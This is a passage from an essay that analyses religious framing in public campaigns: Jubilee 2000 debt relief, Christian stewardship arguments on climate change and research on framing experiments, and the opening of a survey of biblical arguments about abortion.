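Dent took the date from the millennium, which he called a *kairos*, a Greek word that Christians use for a decisive moment. The date also let him present the amnesty as a single event, unlike the biblical jubilee, which had a fixed date but recurred. Lean (1998) explained in *Meet the debt-busters* that countries could not come back a few years later to ask for more, so creditors could lift the burden without giving up the principle that borrowers repay.

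Dent and Peters called debt a "new slavery" and also took a lesson from the campaign against slavery, which Dent's ancestor Thomas Fowell Buxton had led in Parliament after William Wilberforce. They believed the abolitionists had achieved little while arguing over how to make slavery milder, and won soon after demanding immediate and total abolition. In May 1998 about 50,000 people formed a human chain around the summit of the leading industrial countries in Birmingham, under the slogan "Make a Chain, Break the Chains of Debt".

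By then a coalition of some 80 organisations was running the campaign. Advocacy International's *Jubilee 2000* gives the side of its director, Ann Pettifor, whom a network of British charities had recruited in 1994 to lead their work on debt. In this account, a small group of evangelical Christians pressed the charities to adopt Dent's name. Lean reports that the larger organisations later played down the founders' part and claimed to have started the campaign themselves.

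In November 1998 campaigners from many countries met in Rome and agreed to demand, at a minimum, a one-off cancellation of the poorest countries' unpayable debts by the end of 2000, through a fair and transparent process. This is the fullest statement of what Jubilee 2000 wanted, and it takes little from Leviticus beyond the idea of a release in a set year.

By limiting their demand to "unpayable" debt, campaigners conceded that a country that could afford to repay should do so, and reassured creditors that they would lose little. But they used the word both for debt that nobody would ever repay and for debt that a country could repay only by causing its people unacceptable harm. Cancelling the first kind costs creditors almost nothing, but it also frees almost no money for clinics. Lean gives the example of Mozambique, where a huge relief effort had reduced annual payments only from $104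 million to $100 million. Cancelling debt that a government is repaying frees money that creditors would otherwise receive.

### The Catholic contribution

John Paul II had linked the two jubilees in 1994, in a letter on preparing for the Holy Year of 2000. He urged Christians to propose it as a time for "reducing substantially, if not canceling outright", the debts that threatened many nations. His wording was much looser than the coalition's, since a creditor could claim to have complied after almost any large reduction. He later described debt relief in *Novo Millennio* as a gesture of generosity. Pettifor counted it among the campaign's achievements that people had come to see cancellation as justice rather than charity. The law in Leviticus is closer to her view, because a family's right to its land did not depend on the buyer's goodwill.

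Donnelly (2007), in *Making the Case for Jubilee*, describes what the Church contributed beyond the pope's support, through its justice and peace offices, relief agencies, research institutes and bishops' conferences. She concentrates on a 1987 Vatican statement and a 1989 statement by the American bishops. She argues that the Church got senior policymakers to discuss the ethics of debt, and so strengthened the claim that excessive repayments were unjust. Lysaught, who draws heavily on Donnelly, adds that Catholic documents at first stressed reform of the financial system and put more weight on debt cancellation as 2000 approached.

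The American bishops began their 1999 argument by granting that lending is legitimate and that the moral presumption is that borrowers should repay. That presumption can give way if the government that borrowed was illegitimate, if officials stole the money, or if repayment prevents people from meeting their basic needs. In most cases the people who bore the cost of repayment had no say in the borrowing and did not benefit from it. This argument does not depend on Leviticus, just as the bishops' judgments on nuclear weapons did not depend on Isaiah.

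Donnelly also discusses Zambia, where churches and their allies pressed their own government as well as its creditors. They wanted the government to spend the savings from debt relief on reducing poverty and to be open about any new loans. Her claim about policymakers is harder to assess, because economists were telling many of the same officials that the debts could not be collected.

### Why conservative politicians listened

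The political scientist Joshua Busby interviewed campaigners, officials and legislators to find out why governments had agreed to give up money for a moral cause. In *Bono Made Jesse Helms Cry*, Busby (2007) argues that a frame is most likely to succeed when the policy is cheap and the frame matches the country's values. The frame also needs receptive "policy gatekeepers", people who can block or delay a decision. Even an expensive policy can succeed if the gatekeepers think the values at stake are important enough.

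The United States had an unusually large number of gatekeepers who could block debt relief, and Republicans controlled Congress. The Irish singer Bono, the campaign's best-known advocate, asked about each stage, "Who can stop this from happening?" Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, was one such person, and he was known for equating foreign aid with throwing money down ratholes. Bono met him in September 2000 and talked about the biblical origin of the jubilee. Helms then backed debt relief. Bono claimed that the senator had wept, which Busby thinks may be apocryphal, but Mark Lagon, a former aide, remembered Helms as a "bit choked up about children in need". Lagon also said that Christian conservatives had reached Helms before Bono did.

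Spencer Bachus, an Alabama Republican who chaired a House subcommittee that could have held up the bill, called it a gift to the poor in celebration of Christ's two-thousandth birthday. The anniversary moved him at least as much as the biblical law did. Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and two senior House Republicans, Jim Leach and John Kasich, were persuaded mainly on financial and practical grounds. Summers thought it "phony" to keep lending poor countries money so that they could repay old loans. Sonny Callahan, who chaired the subcommittee that controlled the money, gave way to pressure. He told Busby that he had made "a little fuss" and "incurred the wrath of the church community worldwide".

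That wrath came from letters, calls and visits in a few districts, since the campaign had no mass following in the United States. Organisers expected up to 30,000 people at a Washington rally in April 2000, but Religion News Service (2000) put the crowd at 2,000 or 3,000. Summers later said that refusing debt relief would not have been a political disaster. In July the House voted 216 to 211 for an amendment that increased the funding, with 26 Republicans in favour, several of them religious conservatives. Busby concludes that financial arguments alone would not have produced a majority, which is plausible given the five-vote margin.

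Busby's comparison of countries is weaker evidence. For each of the seven leading industrial countries, he compared the share of people who called themselves religious with the country's share of the loans the seven had made to poor countries. France, at 49.97 per cent religious, fell just below his threshold for a good match with the frame, and Britain, at 51.5 per cent, just above it. Cost alone accounts for the order in which the seven promised to cancel all such loans. The United States, Britain, Italy and Canada, which had small shares of the loans, promised before Germany, France and Japan. West Germans were more religious than the British, but Germany promised later than Britain.

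In Japan few people knew Leviticus, so campaigners and other governments presented debt relief as a test of the country's contribution to the international community. Takehiko Nakao, a finance ministry official, told Busby that Japan tends to support an initiative if the rest of the group does. The demand could spread without scripture, but only after governments elsewhere had accepted it. Campaigners in Germany similarly reminded people of the debt relief their country had received after the Second World War.

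The best evidence for the jubilee frame may be that earlier campaigns without it failed. Development and religious groups in the United States ran a Debt Crisis Network from 1985 to 1990 and a Debt Action Coalition from 1991 to 1993. Both dissolved, partly because activists could not find a "handle" for influencing policymakers. Benford wanted scholars to study failed cases like these. However, conditions had also changed by the time Jubilee 2000 succeeded. The Cold War had ended, most rich economies were doing well, and in 1996 creditors had already accepted some relief under a scheme for heavily indebted poor countries.

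### Objections

Finance ministries worried most about moral hazard, the risk that forgiving one set of borrowers encourages others to borrow recklessly. Campaigners replied that the amnesty would happen only once. A Harvard economist pointed out in the Hoover Digest that biblical jubilees are supposed to recur every fifty years. Buyers in Leviticus knew when the release was coming and could allow for it, whereas modern lenders learned of theirs after they had lent. A one-off amnesty also discourages future default only if borrowers believe that it won't be repeated. Rich countries agreed to a further round of cancellation in 2005, and Pope Francis asked for another in 2024.

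Sachs had a better reply, that lenders also respond to incentives. If the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had to write down bad loans to realistic values, they might lend more carefully. The Harvard economist found this impressive but still preferred sound legal institutions, education and economic stability as ways to help poor countries grow.

Critics also said that corrupt governments would waste the savings. Dent's conditions were one answer, and creditors imposed their own by requiring each government to write a plan for reducing poverty in consultation with local groups. Allan Meltzer, who chaired a commission that reviewed the lenders, said in Christianity Today's *How to Spell Debt Relief* (2001) that these plans were still only exhortation. Dan Driscoll-Shaw, who had coordinated the American campaign, objected to the conditions because, he said, the lenders had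 long financed corrupt regimes and had no right to supervise anyone. A World Bank official did not deny that the Bank had knowingly lent to such regimes for political reasons during the Cold War. Campaigners could therefore also cite corruption as a reason to cancel the debts.

The charge that campaigners misused the text is strong if they claimed to apply the law as written. They extended it to foreigners, turned a recurring release into a single one and attributed to Leviticus a rule about loans that is in Deuteronomy. Sylvia Keesmaat, a biblical scholar who worked with the Canadian campaign, defended them in Sojourners' *Jubilee 2000* (1998), arguing that forgiveness of debt and release from slavery are themes of the whole Bible, although the word "jubilee" occurs only a few times. John Paul II likewise spoke of interpreting the biblical jubilee for the contemporary world. If the jubilee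 is read as an analogy, Leviticus 25 and Deuteronomy 15 do support the principle behind it, that debt should not permanently deprive a family of its livelihood. Opponents could have cited Deuteronomy 15:3, which lets creditors collect from foreigners, but the ones Busby describes argued from incentives and corruption instead.

### What the campaign asked for and what it got

The four questions have unusually definite answers for Jubilee 2000. The people harmed lived in indebted countries whose governments paid creditors before funding clinics and schools. John Patrick Ngoyi, a Nigerian priest, described them in Sojourners as "The woman who can't get medicine. The girl who can't go to school." Archbishop Medardo Mazombwe of Zambia said that each Zambian owed $750, in a country where income per head was just over $250. A few rich governments, the IMF and the World Bank caused the harm by collecting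 repayments.

Debt harmed people less directly than man-stealing did, because the harm came through the debtor government's budget. The American bishops noted that Ethiopia spent four times as much on debt repayments as on health care, while 100,000 of its children died every year of easily preventable diseases. Such figures show how much more a government could have spent on health care, but not that it would have done so. The economist Stephen Smith told Christianity Today that repayments took up so much of these budgets more because economies were badly mismanaged than because debts were especially high.

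The campaign had addressed its demand to particular people and set a deadline, so it could measure how far the results fell short. Heads of government meeting at Cologne in June 1999 promised about $27 billion in new relief, valued in present-day terms, and tens of thousands of protesters surrounded that summit too. More than 20 million people eventually signed the campaign's petition. But in December 2000 the British coalition admitted that creditors had scheduled only about a third of the $300 billion it wanted them to cancel, according to Christianity Today's *Jubilee 2000 Will Disband as Planned But Its Work Will Continue* (2000). The magazine later gave a lower figure of $34 billion for 22 countries, out of more than $207 billion that the 41 poorest countries owed.

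Part of the gap came from the procedure. Under Leviticus, everyone receives the release in the same year, without a test. Creditors required a country to follow approved economic policies for several years before they reduced its stock of debt, and by the end of 2000 only Uganda had reached that point. They also set their own threshold for "unsustainable" debt, which after Cologne was 150 per cent of a country's annual exports. Dent complained that this excluded countries that could not afford any level of debt, and that Nigeria, which owed Britain more than all the other low-income countries together, was not on the list.

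The cost to the United States was small, which fits Busby's condition of low cost. In October 2000 Congress approved $435 million, which Christianity Today thought the average American had barely noticed, although Summers regarded it as a big amount for foreign aid. In 2005, after a further campaign, rich governments agreed to cancel what the qualifying countries still owed to the World Bank, the IMF and the African Development Bank, potentially another $57.5 billion. Lysaught cites an estimate of $130 billion cancelled for 36 countries by 2015. According to World Bank figures in Busby's article, debt payments by the countries in the scheme fell from 23.5 per cent of government revenue in 1998-99 to 11.7 per cent in 2005. These countries had therefore been repaying a good part of their supposedly unpayable debt, and relief did free money.

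The deadline also ended the campaign in Britain, where the coalition dissolved as planned at the end of 2000. Dent objected that campaigns in other countries were just reaching their peak, and suggested carrying on under a name such as "Jubilee Harvest".

### The appeal of 2025

Pope Francis used the Catholic Church's next ordinary Holy Year, in 2025, to renew the appeal. Independent Catholic News' *Pope Francis urges Debt cancellation for Jubilee Year* reports that he called for creditors to cancel all or most of the debts of the world's poorest countries. He also asked for "a new international financial architecture". Wooden's *Debt relief* (2024) compares this with John Paul II's appeal and notes that Francis wanted international reforms that would bring lasting relief and promote care for the earth.

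Francis appointed a commission of more than 30 economists and other experts, led by Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate, and Martín Guzmán, a former Argentine economy minister. The campaign page *Sign our Jubilee debt petition* (2025) announced the launch of their report at the Vatican on 20 June 2025. The report called for urgent relief, restructuring and reform of international finance. Creditors had reached no agreement comparable to the one at Cologne when the Holy Year closed in January 2026.

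The biblical text and the papal authority were the same as in 2000, but the creditors had changed. World Mission's *Debt Relief for Poor Countries A Matter of Justice* explains that private investors now hold more of the debt, so campaigners must negotiate with many more creditors. Jubilee 2000 had faced a small group of governments and the institutions they controlled. Its leaders next wanted to address middle-income countries such as Mexico and Brazil, whose $3.25 trillion of debt was largely owed to private lenders. Christianity Today had warned in 2001 that private banks were less willing to discuss write-offs.

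The 2025 appeal also lacked some of what Dent and the coalition had added to the biblical law. A Holy Year is a Catholic event that recurs every 25 years, while people of any religion or none could mark the turn of the millennium. Reforming the financial system has no natural completion date, and nobody could say that the leaders at any one summit had refused it. Francis called for debts to be cancelled as plainly as the earlier campaign had, but as one item in a larger programme.

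## Stewardship of creation: a frame with a diffuse wrong

The dispute over stewardship starts from two verses in Genesis. In Genesis 1:28 God blesses the first human beings and tells them to fill the earth, subdue it and have dominion over every living thing. In Genesis 2:15 he puts the man in the garden of Eden to till it and keep it. The Hebrew verbs for "subdue" and "have dominion" are forceful, and other biblical writers use the first to describe conquering a country. The verbs in the second verse are gentler. The one translated "till" can also mean "serve", and the one translated "keep" also appears in the blessing "The Lord bless you and keep you".

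A steward manages property for its owner. Neither verse contains the word, but Christians who speak of stewardship read the command to rule in light of the verse about the garden. On this reading, people have power over the earth as God's managers and must answer to him for its condition. Critics of Christianity, and some Christians, have read the command as permission to use nature as people please.

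Neither verse defines an offence. A buyer in Leviticus knew the year in which he had to return a field, but Genesis sets no limit on tilling.

### White's charge and the Christian reply

Lynn White, a historian of medieval technology, brought the dispute to a wide audience in a lecture to American scientists in December 1966. White (1967) argued in *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* that Christianity "bears a huge burden of guilt" for environmental damage. Nelson and Sauer (2016) write in *The Long Reach of Lynn White Jr.'s "The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis"* that scholars regarded the article as a classic within a few years.

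White dated the damage to about 1850, when Europeans and North Americans joined science to technology on a large scale. He traced both to the medieval West and looked there for the attitudes behind them. His most original evidence was a heavy plough, used by some northern European peasants from the late seventh century, that turned the soil over and needed eight oxen. No peasant owned eight, so villagers pooled their animals and divided the land by what each had contributed rather than by what each family needed. White thought this changed people from part of nature into exploiters of it. He saw the same attitude in Frankish calendars from shortly before 830, which show men ploughing, felling trees and butchering pigs.

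He then connected these habits to doctrine. In pagan antiquity, people believed that every tree and spring had a guardian spirit, which they had to placate before cutting or damming anything. Christian missionaries destroyed that belief and taught instead that God had planned creation for human benefit. White called Western Christianity the most human-centred religion the world had seen.

White saw a difficulty in his own case. The Greek-speaking East was just as Christian as the West and read the same Genesis, but it produced no marked technological innovation after the late seventh century. He attributed the contrast to a difference in piety, since Greek Christians valued contemplation and Latin Christians valued action. If so, the creation story cannot by itself account for the damage.

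White, a churchman, thought more science and technology would not end the crisis until people found a new religion or rethought the old one. He proposed Francis of Assisi, who had treated animals as brothers and sisters, as a patron saint for ecologists, and John Paul II gave Francis that title in 1979.

As a frame, White's argument is unusual in blaming a belief that most people in the West had held for centuries, often without knowing that it was Christian. Christians answered by defending their scriptures. In 1970 the evangelical writer Francis Schaeffer published *Pollution and the Death of Man*, which reprinted White's article and criticised paganism at length. Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *The Historical Roots of Our Ecologic Crisis* (2014) recommends that criticism as a guide to why many evangelicals now reject environmentalism as a false religion. Other theologians developed stewardship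 as an alternative to dominion. Their reading was a good answer to the charge that the Bible permits pollution, but it did not identify any polluter.

Later survey research on White's thesis is contradictory, according to *Eco-anxiety, Psychology, and Theological Beliefs About Creation*. American evangelicals tend to support environmental protection less than other people do, partly because many are Republicans. *An (Un)Holy Trinity* found that the difference between believers' and non-believers' distress about climate change disappeared after controlling for left-right politics. Church leaders' adoption of stewardship does not seem to have changed American congregations much. In The Daily Climate's *Has there been a "greening" of Christianity?*, a researcher reports that environmental concern among Christians in the United States has not risen over two decades and may have fallen.

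### The search for an act

Christian campaigners who wanted more than a change of attitude had to decide which acts counted as bad stewardship. In November 2002 the Evangelical Environmental Network, an American group, began a campaign called "What Would Jesus Drive?" The name was adapted from "What would Jesus do?", a question many young evangelicals wore on bracelets. The organisers bought advertisements and visited car manufacturers in Detroit to ask for more efficient vehicles.

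The slogan focused on the choice of a car and the driver responsible for it. It was easy to remember and to mock. The Gospels do not settle whether a farmer or a mother of five may drive a truck, so motorists had to decide for themselves what compliance meant. One motorist's choice has no measurable effect on the climate, and any harm it does falls on strangers the driver will never meet.

In February 2006, 86 evangelical leaders, including the Californian pastor Rick Warren, signed a statement called the Evangelical Climate Initiative. They asked the federal government to require cuts in carbon dioxide emissions through market-based methods such as cap-and-trade. Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions and companies buy and sell permits within the limit. This was a concrete demand that Congress could accept or reject. But the signatories took the mechanism from economists,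 and a Christian could accept everything they said about Genesis and still prefer a carbon tax, nuclear power or no law at all. Other prominent evangelicals had already urged the National Association of Evangelicals, the movement's main umbrella body, to take no position on global warming because its members disagreed. The House of Representatives passed a cap-and-trade bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on one.

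British campaigners found a more exact demand in divestment, the sale of shares in fossil-fuel companies. *Prophets With Enchantment* (Edwards and Malcolm, 2025), a study of Christian climate activists in the UK, describes how the small group Operation Noah spent over a decade pressing the Church of England to divest, partly from inside the Church. The Church's national investment bodies decided to divest in June 2023. Operation Noah's demand was as precise as Jubilee 2000's, because it asked a named body to sell identifiable shares and anyone could check whether the shares had been sold.

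The weakness of divestment is that it does not directly stop the harm. When a church sells its shares, somebody else buys them and the company can go on drilling. The Church's investment managers had long argued that they could do more good by remaining shareholders and voting for change. Supporters of divestment reply that a church should not profit from damage, whatever effect its sale has on the company. This argument about complicity works only for people who already regard drilling for oil as wrong. Genesis does not settle whether it is wrong, because a steward may use what he looks after.

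### The cry of the earth and the cry of the poor

Pope Francis gave the stewardship frame a human victim, the poor. In *Laudato si'*, his 2015 encyclical (papal letter), he asked people to hear "both the cry of the earth and the cry of the poor". Edwards and Malcolm trace the phrase to Leonardo Boff, a Brazilian theologian in the liberation theology movement, which began in Latin America and reads the Bible from the perspective of the poor.

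The two cries strengthen each other. Few people deny that poisoning a river wrongs the community that fishes in it, even if they disagree about whether anyone can wrong the river itself. Poor people depend heavily on farming and fishing, have little money to protect themselves or move, and have done least to warm the climate. Francis also wrote that rich countries owe poor ones an "ecological debt". This reversed the charge that finance ministries had made against Jubilee 2000, since the countries that owed money were now the creditors.

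Francis rejected the view that dominion permits exploitation, and relied on the command in Genesis 2:15 to till and keep the garden. He wanted governments to replace fossil fuels without delay, and he also asked for changes in consumption, finance, politics and prayer. He feared that trade in carbon credits would become a new form of speculation, whereas the American evangelicals had asked Congress for a market in permits nine years earlier. They shared his belief that Christians must protect creation and the poor from carbon dioxide emissions, but that belief did not determine which law either should support.

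Researchers disagree about how much the encyclical achieved. *The perceived potential of religion in mitigating climate change* cites studies that found more commitment to climate action after the encyclical's publication. To illustrate how hard it is to recruit believers through such appeals, *An (Un)Holy Trinity* cites research on American Catholics whom the encyclical left torn between competing loyalties.

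### The Cornwall Alliance

By then, a rival group of Christians had for years been using stewardship and concern for the poor to oppose limits on emissions. *The Cornwall Declaration on Environmental Stewardship*, published in 2000 by a group of Jews, Catholics and Protestants, credited liberty, science and technology with great improvements in health, nutrition and life expectancy, and expressed hope that these would reach more of the world's people. It described human beings as producers and stewards, and objected that environmentalists too often saw them only as consumers and polluters. It also argued that a clean environment is a costly good that societies can afford once they grow richer.

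In 2005 the theologian Calvin Beisner founded the organisation now called the Cornwall Alliance for the Stewardship of Creation, in reaction to the evangelicals who were campaigning against global warming. Its argument has several steps:

- God told people to fill and subdue the earth as a blessing, so a good steward makes it more productive. The parable of the talents, in which a master punishes the servant who buried his money instead of investing it, supports this.
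- A wise creator would have made a robust climate. After the flood God promised Noah that seedtime and harvest would not cease while the earth remained (Genesis 8:22), so catastrophic warming is unlikely.
- Poor people need cheap energy for clean water, cooking and hospitals, and the cheapest has often come from coal, oil and gas.
- Limits on emissions raise the price of energy, so Christians who care about the poor should oppose them.

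This counter-frame answers all four questions, and does so more specifically than its opponents do. The victim is a family without electricity. Legislators harm that family by making fuel expensive, and they can stop by voting no. That demand is also the easiest kind to satisfy, because it only requires inaction.

The point about energy is strong, since smoke from cooking over wood and dung kills millions of people a year. But it is a better argument for exempting poor countries from limits, or for helping them pay for electricity, than for leaving American power stations alone. The case for leaving them alone therefore depends mostly on the claim that warming will be mild. If warming harms poor farmers more than expensive energy does, concern for the poor supports the opposite policy. Genesis 8:22 is weak evidence that warming will be mild, because Genesis later describes a seven-year famine.

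The belief that God would not allow a climate disaster does affect opinion. *Telling Americans God is In Control of Earth's Future Saps Their Concern About Climate Change* describes an experiment on more than 3,300 American adults. One group read an invented article saying religious scholars agree that God controls the earth's future, a second read the same article with humans in control, and a third read nothing. The article about God's control reduced concern about climate change.

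### Experiments on stewardship messages

Severson and Coleman (2015), in *Moral Frames and Climate Change Policy Attitudes*, also tested an appeal to stewardship, comparing it with several alternatives. They recruited 360 American adults through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read one of seven messages and then rated four policies: regulation of carbon, a petrol tax, a carbon tax and climate treaties. Pacific Standard's *How to Break Through Climate Change Apathy* (2015) gives the wording. In the religious message, people had "a Biblical duty" to protect the environment because they were God's stewards. In the secular version, they had a moral duty to protect a world that people share with all other life.

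The secular message and a warning of "dire consequences for the poor" both raised support for the policies. The religious message did not, although Severson and Coleman had expected it to appeal to conservatives. With only about 50 people for each message, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The warning about the poor also narrowed the gap between liberals and conservatives, and its success is some encouragement for Francis's approach.

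McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) ran a much larger study, *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*, which accounted for the opposing messages Americans hear. In early 2014 they gave each of 1,591 people one of ten invented news articles. The basic article reported that scientists and others were urging cuts in greenhouse gases. Longer versions each added about 300 words on how cuts would help the economy, national security, public health or the stewardship of God's creation. Half of the articles ended with 142 words summarising the claims of people who deny human-caused climate change.

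Readers then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how cuts would affect what their article had discussed. The table shows how far each group's average differed from that of people who had read only the basic article.

| Argument in the article | Alone | Followed by the denial text |
|---|---|---|
| Economic opportunity | +1.16 | +0.83 |
| National security | +1.00 | +0.66 |
| Public health | +0.36 | +0.21 (not significant) |
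| Christian stewardship | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.47 |

Stewardship was the weakest argument when it appeared alone. Its effect was larger when it appeared with the denial text, but that increase came entirely from non-religious readers. McCright and colleagues suspect that the increase is an accident of their sample, in which 44 per cent of people had no religion. Among Christians, the stewardship article made no difference with or without the denial text.

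Christians in the study agreed more strongly than non-religious people that cutting emissions would be good stewardship, by 0.62 of a point, but they scored 0.32 lower on a separate measure of support for aggressive cuts. Both comparisons control for politics, age, education and several other differences.

The denial text had a clearer effect than any of the positive arguments. Judging by the published coefficients, it lowered support for cutting emissions by about 0.64 of a point among extremely conservative readers and 0.28 among moderates, and had essentially no effect on extremely liberal ones. The denial text attacked the science and made no religious argument, so the study did not test the Cornwall Alliance's case.

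The most favourable results come from the psychologists Faith Shin and Jesse Preston, whose *Green as the gospel* reports three studies with 1,389 people in all. The first, a survey of 292 people according to the Illinois News Bureau, found that people who believed in stewardship tended to hold greener attitudes, while those who believed in dominion tended to hold less green ones. In the second, religious participants read Bible passages on stewardship, passages on dominion or an unrelated text. Those who read about stewardship expressed more concern about climate change than either of the other groups. Pacific Standard's *How to Convince Christians to Take Action on Climate Change* reports that 588 people took part in this experiment and that the dominion passages did not reduce belief in climate change. In the third, reading from *Laudato si'* strengthened people's belief in climate change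 and their sense that it was a moral issue, but the effect depended on how well they thought of the pope.

Differences in design may partly explain the conflict with McCright and colleagues' findings. Shin and Preston gave believers scripture, while the earlier study used a news article that based its argument on scripture. Shin and Preston also measured concern, which may be easier to change than a judgment about policy. Their readers saw no opposing article, but a churchgoer in the United States would eventually see one.

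Later work gives little reason to expect more from careful wording. *Green and Good?* (2024) tested five moral frames for climate messages on 715 American adults, with predictions registered in advance. It reports that matching a message to a reader's moral values did not increase support for climate policy, while a mismatch made the message seem less effective. The frames came from a general theory of morality and did not include stewardship, but stewardship had been expected to work on Christians because it matched its audience.

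Who delivers the message may matter more. The National Catholic Reporter describes research in which American Christians thought the share of their religious leaders who deny human-caused climate change was about five times the true figure of about one in ten. Telling them the true level of agreement among leaders changed their attitudes. Many may never have heard their own clergy on the subject. *Faith without action?* (Healy, Luetz and Hodson, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which only 8 per cent of American churchgoers often heard about climate change in sermons.

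### Why agreement does not become a demand

Active Christian environmentalists almost all agree with the idea of stewardship. Edwards and Malcolm surveyed 319 people in three English dioceses, a Catholic aid agency and two campaign groups, and interviewed 62. In every group, average agreement that God has made humans responsible for stewarding creation was at least 9.3 out of 10. The sample consisted of people already working on climate change, so the result doesn't show what most Christians believe.

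Healy and colleagues analysed an April 2025 survey of 1,295 Australians. Among Christians who went to church at least monthly, 74.3 per cent agreed that the Christian faith helps people to be more environmentally responsible, compared with 12 per cent of people with no religion. The two groups hardly differed in what they did at home, such as recycling or saving energy. Christians were no more likely than others to take civic action for the environment and were the least likely to have voted on an environmental issue. Healy and colleagues blame a lack of confidence that action works and a lack of encouragement from congregations. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey did not test them.

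The four questions point to another reason, which lies in the frame itself. The harm falls on creation, which includes everything, or on the poor, whom the Cornwall Alliance also claims to defend. The act is emitting greenhouse gases, which people do whenever they heat a house or take a bus. Each act is nearly harmless, and even in total there is no sharp line between use and abuse. The culprit is humanity, the steward Genesis appoints, so the audience has to accuse itself. The steward's duty also has no end date.

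Each group therefore supplies its own remedy. In the English dioceses, stewardship meant recycling, solar panels and Eco Church, a scheme that gives awards to greener congregations. Members of Christian Climate Action, a protest group that works within Extinction Rebellion, blamed governments, corporations and an unjust economic system. "We are not going to recycle our way out of the climate crisis," one told Edwards and Malcolm. Many preferred to think of themselves as prophets rather than stewards and, like the Berrigans, cited Jesus overturning the money-changers' tables. Many had also read John Dear's *The Sacrament of Civil Disobedience*, originally written for the Plowshares movement.

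The prophetic frame indicates broadly where blame lies but does not yet identify who specifically is responsible. The demonstrators in Ketelaars's survey seldom assigned blame this abstractly. The activists in Edwards and Malcolm's study readily did, but they were a small and committed group. Those who blamed the system also reported less hope and more grief and rage. They disagreed about what to do as well. Seven of the 62 interviewees had been arrested for acts such as blocking roads, while another turned to silent vigils out of guilt about the drivers stuck in traffic.

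The Evangelical Environmental Network showed how much a narrower wrong can help a campaign. In 2011 it supported a federal rule to cut mercury from coal-fired power stations and presented the rule as a pro-life measure, because mercury can damage the brain of a child in the womb. The campaign could point to a victim, a pollutant, the owners of particular power stations and a regulation that the government could adopt or drop. The government adopted the rule that December. The Cornwall Alliance objected that the network was misusing the term "pro-life", which the Alliance wanted to reserve for opposition to abortion and other deliberate killing.

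## Sanctity of life: a frame with a named act

The Cornwall Alliance had a reason to guard the term "pro-life". Unlike stewardship, the sanctity of life, as opponents of abortion use the phrase, rules out a specific act, which is deliberately ending a human life before birth. A legislature can ban that act, and a court can decide whether a doctor has performed it. The dispute is over whether the act has a victim and what a ban does to the pregnant woman.

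### The argument as its proponents state it

Opponents of abortion often begin with Genesis 9:6 and add Psalm 139, though neither passage mentions abortion. In Genesis, God tells Noah that anyone who sheds human blood will have his own blood shed by human hands, because God made human beings in his image. In the psalm, the speaker thanks God for knitting him together in his mother's womb.

John Paul II gave the fullest Catholic statement of the argument in his 1995 encyclical *Evangelium Vitae* (published by the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales, 2019). He argued that human life belongs to God, so nobody may deliberately kill an innocent human being, and that a new human being exists from fertilisation. He concluded that abortion, as the deliberate killing of that being, is always gravely wrong, whatever good the mother or doctor hopes to achieve by it.

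He conceded that scripture never directly addresses deliberate abortion, but thought it shows such respect for the child in the womb that the commandment "You shall not kill" must cover the child too. He based the second premise on genetics, which he took to show that a fertilised egg already contains the programme of one particular person. He admitted that no experiment can detect a soul, but argued that even a probability that an embryo is a person is enough to forbid killing it.

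The first premise needs the word "innocent" because Genesis 9:6 prescribes death for a killer. John Paul II accepted killing in self-defence. He also accepted the death penalty in principle, though he thought it was by then almost never justified. A fetus cannot have attacked anybody, so in his view neither exception applies.

### Exodus 21:22 and the status of the fetus

Opponents of this argument cite Exodus 21:22–23, in which men who are fighting strike a pregnant woman so that "her children come out". If no harm follows, the man responsible pays a fine to her husband. If harm does follow, the penalty is "life for life". The passage does not specify whether the harm is to the woman or to her children.

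Rabbis of the first centuries read the "harm" in Exodus 21 as harm to the woman, so a man who kills the fetus pays compensation and faces death only if the woman dies. Irshai (2023), in *A Fetus Is Not an Independent Life*, collects the related rulings and finds four stages in them. For the first forty days the embryo is "merely water". From then until labour it is part of its mother, like her thigh. During labour it is a separate but lesser life, so a midwife may cut it up to save the mother, "for her life takes precedence over its life". Once most of it has emerged, nobody may kill it to save her.

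Irshai concludes that nothing in these texts implies a ban on abortion before labour. Jonathan Sacks, a former British chief rabbi, drew a stricter conclusion from the same tradition in an essay published by the Rabbi Sacks Legacy. He held that a fetus is a potential person whom the law must protect, and that Judaism permits abortion only to save the mother's life or to protect her from a life-threatening illness. He wrote that Jewish and Catholic practice are close, but that only Catholics regard abortion as murder.

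The Jews who translated Exodus into Greek in the third century BCE read the verse differently again. In their version, quoted in English in Sefaria's *Abortion Law and Ethics*, the man pays a fine if the child comes out "not fully formed", but must give a life for a life if it is formed. Kugel, in *Is Abortion Legal?*, explains that the translators took "no harm" to mean an early miscarriage, before the fetus had recognisable limbs. The early Christians used this Greek Bible. Carvalho's *The Bible and Abortion* (2023) traces the distinction between formed and unformed fetuses through Augustine and Aquinas. According to Sacks, a pope first ruled in 1588 that abortion at any stage was murder. Gregory XIV reversed the ruling three years later, and Pius IX restored it in 1869. John Paul II responded to this history by saying that Christians who disagreed about when the soul arrives had never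 hesitated to condemn abortion.

American evangelicals disputed the verse's meaning just before abortion became a national cause for them. In 1968 the Old Testament scholar Bruce Waltke argued that the fine in the verse shows God does not regard the fetus as a soul. *Abortion and Mosaic Law*, a 1973 article in Christianity Today, disputed his reading on the basis of the Hebrew. It argued that the verb for "come out" is the ordinary one for a live birth, and that Hebrew has a separate word for miscarriage. It also argued that translators had inserted the word "further" before "harm", which made the loss of the child look like a lesser injury. On this reading the man is fined for causing a premature birth, but the penalty is a life for a life if either mother or child dies.

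The point about "further" is sound, but the article granted that most commentaries and translations took the verse to describe a miscarriage. Few premature babies could have survived in the ancient world. The Babylonian laws of Hammurabi also set a fine for causing a miscarriage and required a death if the woman died, which makes the rabbis' reading more natural. The verse still cannot settle the moral question for either side. The 1973 article acknowledged that a Christian could accept its interpretation and still favour more liberal laws, and a fine for a fetal death caused in a brawl does not show that deliberate abortion is permissible.

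### The pregnant woman as the person harmed

Many supporters of legal abortion reject the second premise and hold that a fetus, at least early in pregnancy, is not yet a person. Others say the argument fails even if the fetus is a person. The philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson made the best-known case for this in 1971. She asked readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he uses their kidneys for nine months. The violinist is a person with a right to life, but Thomson argued that this right does not entitle him to use somebody else's body.

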